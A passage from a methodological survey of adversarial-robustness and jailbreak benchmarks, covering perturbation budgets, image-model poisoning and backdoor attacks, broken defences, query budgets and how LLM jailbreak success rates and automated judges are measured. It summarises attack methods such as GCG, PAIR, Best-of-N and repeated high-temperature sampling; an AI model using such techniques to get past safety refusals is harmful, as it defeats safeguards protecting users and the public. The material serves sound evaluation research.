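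Dong and colleagues infer that a comparison at one budget can't fully establish that one defence is better. That is true of claims about all budgets, but their example does less to weaken narrower claims. Both models were trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, and 0.15 is almost five times as large. It is also well above 0.1, which Carlini already considered too large. The score at 8/255 is still useful for comparing how well the models resist changes up to that size.

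The points on a curve are upper bounds on robustness, like any attack result, so two measured curves may cross because the attack works less well on one of the models. Croce and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues' benchmark for leaving out some of the best attacks and defences, and note that a few of the benchmark's results suggest more robustness than the original papers reported. Better attacks could move the crossing point or remove it.

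Curves have remained in use despite these problems. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a larger benchmark from the same line of work, still uses them as its measure. Scionis and colleagues, who found that the ranking of their 20 defences changed a lot between budgets, argue that evaluation should use the whole curve. Curves are most useful when one model stays ahead at every plausible budget, because the choice of budget then doesn't affect which model ranks first.

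Very large budgets are useful for checking that an attack works. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%. At ε = 0.5, every picture can be turned solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. An attack that leaves accuracy well above that level isn't working properly. DEEPSEC's FGSM at ε = 0.2 might have been useful as such a check, but it gives little reason to prefer NAT to IGR.

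### Is a budget of 8/255 unrealistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack with the standard budget of 8/255 is "unrealistically strong". They reason that the altered images are so easy to detect that a simple filter would stop almost all of them in practice.

Lorenz and colleagues' detector uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine patterns. AutoAttack's changes leave a recognisable trace in the strength of these patterns. They train a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to separate altered pictures from clean ones. They then multiply the share of pictures on which an attack fools the network by the share of altered pictures that the detector misses. The table gives the product, the rate of undetected success, for a detector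 that uses only the picture.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 0.00% | 11.00% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 0.33% | 27.32% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 2/255 | 9.75% | 45.67% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | 14.85% | 48.84% |
| C&W | 42.67% | 48.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% |

The first row supports the argument, but the other rows count against it. A budget is a maximum, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can choose to change each value by only 1/255. On the small ImageNet pictures, this raises undetected success from 11% to about 49%. AutoAttack makes large changes because its main attacks search for the most damaging picture within the budget, without stopping early. C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works, and they escape detection about half the time. A second detector, which also uses the network's internal signals,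 is much better at catching small AutoAttack changes on ImageNet, but it still misses 52% of the DeepFool pictures.

The detector probably also had an advantage a real defender wouldn't have, because Lorenz and colleagues apparently trained a separate version for each attack, much as DEEPSEC set its detectors' thresholds separately for each one. If each test used equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures when the attack was AutoAttack and about 42% when it was DeepFool. A single detector would have roughly the same false-alarm rate in both tests.

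None of the attacks in the table is designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its suspicion score to the loss and search for a picture that both fools the network and passes the detector. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke The Odds are Odd with an attack that took its detector into account, and Dong and colleagues cite work from 2017 that bypassed ten detection methods. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a result from attacks that ignore the Fourier detector, though they don't prove that it would fail too.

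Some detectors fail even against attacks that take no account of them. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, used such attacks to reduce the detection rate of AmI, a detector for face-recognition models, to 0%. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that this evaluation counted only the attacks AmI missed, and that AmI with different settings still works against the same attack. But a defence whose settings were changed after an attack needs to be tested with a new attack.

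The budget is meant to keep the correct label the same, and even an easily detected change can do that. Lorenz and colleagues write that AutoAttack seems to alter pictures "beyond reasonable class boundaries", but their experiments measure whether software can detect the alteration. An altered picture can contain an obvious statistical trace and still plainly show a cat.

Part of their argument may still hold. All their attacks targeted a network with no adversarial training, which tiny changes are enough to fool. Attackers have to make larger changes to fool the top networks on RobustBench, and larger changes may be harder to hide from a detector. A robust network with a detector in front of it could therefore be considerably harder to attack than the network's RobustBench score suggests. Testing this would require attacking the network and detector together.

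A model's robust accuracy can't be lower against small changes than against larger ones, so a score measured at 8/255 with a strong attack is a cautious estimate for anyone who expects changes of, say, up to 1/255. But the model that ranks first at 8/255 may not be the best choice at 1/255, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and when changes are small that loss can outweigh the extra robustness.

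## What happens to published rankings when settings, tuning and computing budgets are made equal?

Papers that use the same threat model can still test their methods on different networks, with different settings and amounts of computation. A uniform platform can remove these differences, which is probably its most useful function. Several published rankings have changed as a result.

### Old results under common settings

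Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared four attacks that tamper with a model's training pictures so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. Two, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, are designed to make the model misclassify one particular picture. The other two, Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, are designed to make it misclassify pictures to which the attacker adds a small patch.

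The researchers first recreated one of the original set-ups for each attack, then varied it, and finally ran all the attacks in a common benchmark. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, recreated | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
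| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 first trained on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Common benchmark, training from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Feature Collision drops from first place to last when the victim uses ResNet-18. Convex Polytope doesn't change in that comparison because its original test already used ResNet-18, so it looks strong partly because the new conditions were closer to those of its original test.

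All four attacks fail almost completely in the last row, where the network is trained from scratch. But three of them were designed to attack fine-tuning, a short period of further training for an existing network, so these failures don't refute the original papers. Clean Label Backdoor's fall from 86% to 1% is stronger evidence against the original result, because its designers intended it for training from scratch, although they allowed pixel changes twice as large. A newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time in the same test, so poisoning a model trained from scratch is possible.

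The paper that introduced Convex Polytope compared it with Feature Collision, but put a hard limit on the change to each pixel only for Convex Polytope. Feature Collision had only a penalty on the overall size of the change. In the shared fine-tuning benchmark on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned pictures, Convex Polytope succeeded 33% of the time and Feature Collision 22%. This lead is less than two standard errors and may be due to chance. With 250 poisoned pictures, Feature Collision led by 93% to 49%. It also led by 49% to 14% on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from ImageNet. A claim that one of these attacks is better should therefore specify at least the dataset and the number of poisoned pictures.

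Attack budgets that look equal may still differ. Poisoning papers usually state the budget as the share of training images that the attacker may alter. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% but increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while Clean Label Backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

Research on transfer attacks had a similar problem with computation. One family of these attacks alters the picture at each step, for example by resizing it, before calculating the gradient, so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of the model used to compute it. DI is an early attack of this kind. Later methods were supposed to improve on it. They often average the gradient over several altered copies, and each copy needs another pass through the model. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable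 Adversarial Image Examples*, gave the methods in this family the same number of copies, DI beat all its successors by a large margin. At least some of the published progress seems to have come from the extra copies.

### The same number of queries for every attack

Counting steps is a poor way to measure an attack's computation. At each step, many attacks need a forward pass through the model to get its output and a backward pass to get the gradient, and an attack with restarts repeats the whole search. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted both kinds of pass and allowed 2,000 in total per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

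AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts an attack's passes through the model, so nobody has to edit the attack itself. When the attack has used all 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct answer and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change found so far, because some attack code returns only the last picture it tried.

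AttackBench then measures how close each attack came to the best result of all the attacks combined. For every picture, it takes the smallest successful change that any of them found, which gives a combined curve of accuracy against the budget ε. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, $A^*$ the area under that curve and $A_i$ the area under the curve for attack $i$, both up to $\varepsilon_0$. The attack's "local optimality" is

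$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies two pictures correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 2 and 4. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ and $A^* = 3$, the average of the two sizes. An attack that needs changes of 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, so it scores (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3) = 50%. The attack's "global optimality" is its average score over the models.

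A score of 100% means that an attack matched the best known result on every picture, but smaller changes that fool the model may exist. All the attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so a defence that blocks gradients could make all of them miss these smaller changes, and the best attack would still score close to 100%. One of the five CIFAR-10 models is k-Winners-Take-All, on which Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had succeeded on many pictures where gradient-based attacks failed.

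The scores also varied greatly between implementations of the same attack. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a public library of attacks, scored 26%. By default, ART's version starts its search from five random points and the original starts from one. The extra starts, which are meant to make an attack more thorough, used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The low score therefore results from ART's default setting combined with AttackBench's limit on passes, and ART's version might do much better with more passes or a single start.

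On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored only 39.1% for ℓ∞ changes, compared with 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR. But the original had scored about 97.5% on CIFAR-10, so either the choice of loss matters much more on ImageNet or something else differs too. Foolbox's version of BIM, a much older attack, scored 98% on ImageNet. Somebody who tested only the original Auto-PGD code would therefore conclude that BIM was far better, even though AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD almost equals it.

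*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the benchmark, advises checking attack code carefully before using it to judge a model. The advice also applies to AttackBench's own ranking, because members of its team wrote AdvLib and several of the top-ranked attacks.

### The same network and training for every defence

RobustBench ranks finished models, whereas Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tried to isolate the effect of the training method. They compared over 20 forms of adversarial training, most of them designed to be fast. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes a new multi-step attack for each training image, while most of the fast methods use only one step.

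On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao trained the same network, ResNet-18, with every method for 100 passes through the data, using no extra or synthetic images. They trained each model three times from different random starts. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack for five of the methods, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time |
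|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 minutes |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 minutes |
| NU-AT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The claim that they match it is well supported, at least for this network and these datasets, but whether they surpass it depends on the baseline. Weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters during training, adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the one-step methods used it too. Against PGD training with weight averaging, LIET, one of Pan and Yao's own methods, is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points (about one standard error) ahead on Tiny-ImageNet.

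Even with training controlled, a strong attack was still needed to compare defences. Under PGD with 50 steps, LIET beats weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 56.0% to 54.2%, but the order reverses under AutoAttack.

### Why equal settings are not equal effort

Using the same techniques for every method can still favour some of them, because a shared configuration can suit one method and severely impair another. Pan and Yao therefore can't conclude that weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of its answers, give no method an advantage just because every method uses them. Even for PGD training alone, the benefit of weight averaging ranged from six points on CIFAR-10 to less than three on Tiny-ImageNet.

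NU-AT's results are harder to interpret. It is almost level with the best method on CIFAR-10 but comes last on CIFAR-100, below the simplest one-step training. The method may be unstable, as Pan and Yao suggest, or it may need different settings on CIFAR-100. They don't describe searching for each method's best settings, so we can't tell which explanation is right. They also reimplemented all the methods in a common framework. This removes accidental differences between codebases but can introduce new errors, and DEEPSEC's reimplementations had several faults.

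Benchmark designers also have to decide which resource to make equal. The FastAT Benchmark gives every method the same number of passes through the data, so PGD training gets almost three times as much computing time as LIET. If the limit were time, LIET could train for longer or use a larger network. AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model, but some attacks stop long before that. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version of DeepFool used about 257 passes, and the one-step attack FGSM used 60.

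AttackBench runs nearly every attack with its default settings. This is convenient and prevents favouritism, but it gives an advantage to attacks that need no tuning, such as the Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack. An attack whose designers expected users to choose a step size for each model may look weak only because it was run with the default.

Researchers can even defend a badly weakened baseline as a "fair comparison". SABRE, which Diallo and Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, filters noise out of a picture before classifying it. Their paper reported 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, although earlier work had reached more than 90%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, called this an incorrect implementation. Diallo and Patras replied that they had set the parameters to allow a fair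 comparison, and had trained the baseline with 7 attack steps instead of 40. Even if both methods used 7 steps, the result provides little evidence about adversarial training as people normally use it.

### One line of evaluation code

A bigger problem with the comparison was that SABRE's own score was wrong. Diallo and Patras had reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Their code wrapped SABRE's filter in BPDA, which replaced the filter's useful gradient with a worse approximation. When Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper, SABRE's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST it fell below 5%, then to 0% when he also increased the attack steps from 7 to 100.

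Diallo and Patras then added a rounding step to the defence. They tried to give this step a usable gradient, but a mistake made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. This time Carlini had to add a BPDA wrapper, again by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 0%, though on a model he trained himself. A third version, with another rounding step and a model supplied by Diallo and Patras, appeared to keep 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack.

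A platform that used BPDA on every defence, or on none, would have overestimated the robustness of one of the two versions, because the wrapper caused the error in the first and corrected it in the second. Adding more attacks would not necessarily have helped, since the original evaluation already included AutoAttack.

Two simple checks would have exposed the problem. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini notes that the SABRE paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no model can exceed about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy with an attack than without one on a set of speech recordings. A platform could run both checks automatically on every defence and withhold a rank until somebody has explained any failure.

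### Three rules for a fair comparison

A "fair" comparison can mean at least three things: giving every method the same configuration, giving every method the same tuning budget, or using the best known result for each method.

Using the same configuration for every method is the right way to find out what happens when only one component changes. The FastAT Benchmark can therefore support the claim that LIET is about as robust as weight-averaged PGD training with this network and training schedule, but it can't show which method would be better after both had been tuned.

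With an equal tuning budget, each method gets the same number of trials, or the same computing time, to find good settings. The evaluator chooses the settings on separate validation data and then tests once. This is the best rule for advising a user who has a similar amount of time for tuning, but the result depends on the size of the budget. If a method has one setting with three possible values, ten trials are enough to try them all. If it has four such settings, there are 81 combinations, and ten trials cover about an eighth of them. The simpler method may win after ten trials but lose after 100, so reporting results at several budgets would be useful. The choice of which values to search also matters, because a poor choice can put a method at a disadvantage however many trials it gets. Neither AttackBench nor the FastAT Benchmark reports a search of this kind.

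A new defence that claims to improve on earlier work should be compared with the best known result for each earlier method, so SABRE's baseline on MNIST should have been above 90%. The best known result is also clearly the right one to use for attacks on a particular defence, because the lowest accuracy anyone has found gives the tightest upper bound on its robustness, however much tuning the attack took. It is less suitable for ranking training methods, because many more people have tried to improve the settings of popular ones.

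### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance, which a single run can't. DEEPSEC's table had no error bars, although one of its attacks varied by several points from run to run. In poisoning research, the original papers on Feature Collision and Convex Polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and the one on Hidden Trigger Backdoor used ten for its randomised tests on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues used 100 for most of theirs. For a success rate $p$ measured over $N$ independent trials, the standard error is

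$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 points with 100. The success rates of two attacks tested ten times each would have to differ by more than 40 points before the gap was clearly more than chance.

The spread between runs can also matter more than the average. ELLE, one of the fast training methods in the FastAT Benchmark, has an average accuracy of 32.5% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. These figures would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. One-step training is prone to this sort of collapse, in which a model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness but stays accurate on unaltered pictures. If that happened here, a paper based on one run could easily have reported 47%, and none of the three models scored close to the 32.5% average. ELLE might still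 suit someone who can train several models and keep the best, but it is probably a poor choice for someone who can train only one.

Error bars reflect only what varies between runs. Using new random starts can reveal unstable training, and using new test images can reveal sampling error, but neither reveals a bad default setting or a bug present in every run. With the faulty wrapper in place, SABRE could have scored high in every run and so had a small error bar.

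## When can attack success rates on language models be compared?

An attack success rate on a language model depends on the attack, the model and who judges the answers. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next.

### What the shared platforms hold constant

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that ten earlier papers on automated attacks used nine different evaluation methods. Nobody had standardised the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generated before the test ended, even though this minor setting could change the success rate by up to 30%.

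They argued that a shared benchmark should cover many kinds of harm, use the same settings for every method, and have a judge that is hard to game. They checked that candidate judges could handle odd cases, such as a response that begins with a refusal and then complies. They also barred anyone from tuning an attack or a defence on 410 of their 510 test goals.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues designed *JailbreakBench* (2024) so that other researchers could cheaply reproduce its results and add to them. They publish the prompts each attack produced, and fix the goals, the judge and the model's settings. They let the attack code vary, because a good attack may have to differ between defences. A third platform, *JailbreakRadar* (2024) by Chu and colleagues, compares almost as many attacks as HarmBench, but on far fewer models.

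| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | JailbreakRadar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack goals | 510, of which 110 involve images | 100 | 160 |
| Attacks in the first evaluation | 18 | 4 | 17 |
| Models | 33 | 4 | 8 |
| What counts as success on a goal | One response to each test prompt, averaged over prompts | One response to the final prompt | At least one success in about 50 attempts |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench make the model choose the most likely next token every time, so a prompt always gets the same response. HarmBench limits responses to 512 tokens and JailbreakBench to 150.

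These rules make results comparable within each table but not between tables. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to a prompt, has a success rate of 31.8% on the model Llama 2 7B Chat in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figures for GCG mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge, and the shorter responses may also have contributed. A paper that compared its own attack's success rate on HarmBench with GCG's published rate on JailbreakBench could report a tenfold improvement even if the attack were no better than GCG.

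JailbreakBench's first scores for defences come from transfer attacks, as DEEPSEC's did. But Chao and colleagues acknowledge that this is possibly the simplest kind of test and gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, calling the new treatment better is a claim about patients outside the trial and about whether survival is the right thing to measure. If the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the rates wouldn't support that claim, however many patients were enrolled.

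For a jailbreak, they define the estimand with a threat model in three parts:

- a success criterion $s$, which states exactly which responses count as harmful;
- a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of attack goals, from which the test goals are a sample;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources.

If the attacker gets one attempt at each goal, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\big],$$

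where $P$ is a goal drawn at random, $\tau(P)$ is the prompt that the attack produces for it, and $L$ gives the model's response. A platform can't observe $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly. It uses a judge in place of $s$ and a list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities the rates are meant to estimate are comparable (a condition they call conceptual coherence) and each rate validly measures its quantity. Using the same procedure for both rates doesn't guarantee this, and it isn't always necessary. For example, a fair comparison of a chatbot's safety in English and French needs different prompts, and perhaps different judges.

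HarmBench shows that the relation between model size and attack success can depend on the success criterion $s$. For most of its goals, a response counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if the code it writes doesn't work. For copyright goals, the response has to contain the protected text. Under the first criterion, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Under the copyright criterion, attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

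They report the general finding that robustness is independent of model size. For these families, that is a reasonable conclusion about how readily a model attempts a harmful task. But a criterion for the damage an attacker could do should also include the model's competence, and by that criterion the larger models might well be less safe.

### One attempt or 392

The most striking mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found is in how papers count attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the settings that control how a model samples words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG.

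For Generation Exploitation, the model generated 392 responses to each prompt, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model selected the most promising one, and the judge evaluated it. For GCG, the judge evaluated one response to the prompt produced by 500 steps of the attack. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of goals on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG's 0.31 is the share on which a single response did.

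This difference alone can turn a feeble method into an impressive one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%.$$

The comparison doesn't show that GCG is the better method, either. With the default settings used in JailbreakBench, GCG tries 512 candidates at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 queries per goal, so it had by far the larger query budget. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would judge responses to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced along the way. This would equalise the number of judged responses but not the computation.

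Repeated attempts can also change the ranking of two methods that are equally good on one attempt. Let $p(P)$ be the chance that one attempt at goal $P$ succeeds. With $K$ independent attempts, the expected success rate is

$$\alpha_K=\mathbb{E}_P\big[1-(1-p(P))^K\big].$$

Suppose that under one setting, attacks on 20 of 100 goals always succeed and attacks on the other 80 never do. Under another setting, attacks on 10 goals always succeed, attacks on 50 succeed a fifth of the time, and attacks on 40 never do. The average success rate on one attempt is 20% in both settings. After 49 attempts on each goal, the share of goals with at least one success is still 20% under the first setting but about 60% under the second, because an attack that works a fifth of the time is almost certain to work at least once in 49 attempts.

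Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 prompts and 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The success rate on one attempt stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. A higher temperature made success less likely on many prompts, but it also gave a small chance to many that had almost none before. So most of the settings hadn't made the models more vulnerable to a single attempt, contrary to what Huang and colleagues had claimed.

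They then tested JailbreakRadar's 160 prompts without any jailbreak method. They sent each prompt unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 responses was. The success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods in JailbreakRadar had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6. The published baseline for sending the prompts unchanged was 0.31, but it allowed just one attempt per prompt.

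The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so we can't say which is really higher, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses. With 160 prompts, the 0.83 also has a margin of error of about six points. But the result is a good reason to include plain repetition, with the same number of attempts, as a baseline for any new method.

Real attackers can often try again, so it is reasonable to count repeated attempts. The right number of attempts, $K$, depends on the situation. An attacker who runs an open model locally can make thousands, while one who uses a company's website may lose their account after a few. Reporting the success rate for several values of $K$ would cover both cases, much as a curve over perturbation budgets does for images.

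It can be hard to decide which queries count as attempts, though. In JailbreakBench, an attack that combines a hand-made template with random search succeeds on 90% of goals on Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, makes 88 queries and never succeeds. But the 25 doesn't include the queries used to develop the template and find a good starting point for the search. An attacker who downloads the finished template needs only 25, while one who has to adapt it to a new model may need many more.

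Papers also use the same name for different counting rules. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, "Top-1" in JailbreakRadar means the share of goals on which at least one version of the attack works. In the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack, it means the success rate of the version that works best across all goals. The same difference in counting produced the accuracies of 50% and 30% in the earlier ten-image example.

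### When the judge makes different mistakes on different models

Even if two success rates have the same goals and the same number of attempts, the judge can still spoil the comparison. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate on one attempt is $\alpha$, the expected score is

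$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, on which the judge is right equally often:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

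Model B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to label B's responses as successes. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% for both models, so reporting it for each model wouldn't reveal the problem.

Errors that are the same for both models do less damage. The difference between the expected scores is then

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B),$$

so a judge with rates of 90% and 30% shrinks every gap to 60% of its true size but leaves the order as it was. A mediocre judge can therefore still produce a correct ranking, as long as it is equally mediocre on every model.

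There is some evidence that judges are not equally accurate across models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed the attack with the hand-made template, noticed that two judges often mistook one kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for a successful attack, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on a GPT model gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

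Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one. They collected 300 pairs of prompts and responses, 100 of them harmless examples meant to confuse a judge, and had three experts label the rest. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to the judges' error rates.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | Expected score if the true rate is 50% | Expected score if it is 10% |
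|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 64.2% | 9.1% | 78% | 67% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 57% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 51% | 21% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 50% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 24% | 12% |

JailbreakBench chose Llama-3-70B as its judge because its parameters are public and it agreed with the human labels most often. If 10% of attacks truly succeeded, every judge tested except Llama Guard would give a measured success rate of about 20% or higher. A defence that stops most attacks could therefore look fairly weak.

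But these error rates can't be constant. If Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 11.6% of all failed attacks, PAIR should have had about a dozen false successes on Llama 2 in JailbreakBench, and it had none. Most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which almost any judge can classify correctly. The errors come from responses that are harder to classify, and how many of those a judge is given depends on the model and the attack. Many of the HarmBench classifier's false positives came from the 100 confusing examples, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found it more accurate than every existing judge on their own test set.

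If we know the judge's error rates for a particular model and attack, we can undo the bias by turning the formula round:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{score}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For model B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The calculation requires people to label a sample of responses for every combination of model and attack, including responses that the judge rejected. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this labelling, and say that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

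False positives distort success rates especially when each goal is attempted many times. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never responds harmfully will appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 responses. An attack that really works 1% of the time would get the same score. Some of the 0.83 for plain repetition may be due to such errors, particularly as very high temperatures tend to produce garbled text.

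False positives also mean a success rate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, unless people check the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did when they re-tested twelve defences.

### How reliable are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of judges against more than 6,000 human labels. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 goals from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT picked out the responses that it considered harmful, and people then rated those. By the paper's own count, they found only 1,437 of 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

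The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced selection of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered prompts and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, so its error rate differed between models.

The title overstates the result a little. People labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks, rightly or wrongly, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. On a normal mixture of responses, the same judges would be right much more often. In preliminary results from a set of stress tests, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found judges robust on HarmBench and more fragile on a benchmark that requires a score from 1 to 6. But the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes, so errors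 among them matter more than the overall accuracy suggests.

Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each goal with small random changes, was the most affected. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add back any real ones that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had rejected.

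The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, a single one is weak evidence that the attack worked. The chance that at least one of ten is harmful would be $1-0.78^{10}\approx 92\%$ if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. On some goals, the four judges nearly all agreed with one another and were consistently wrong, so adding judges wouldn't reliably help either.

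Bin Safi (2026) found large errors in the other direction in *The Missing Compliance Class*. She sent the same 900 attack prompts to two models and had eight language models grade the responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table gives the share that each grader counted as compliance. The last row comes from human annotators who rated about 90 to 100 responses from each model.

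| Grader | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
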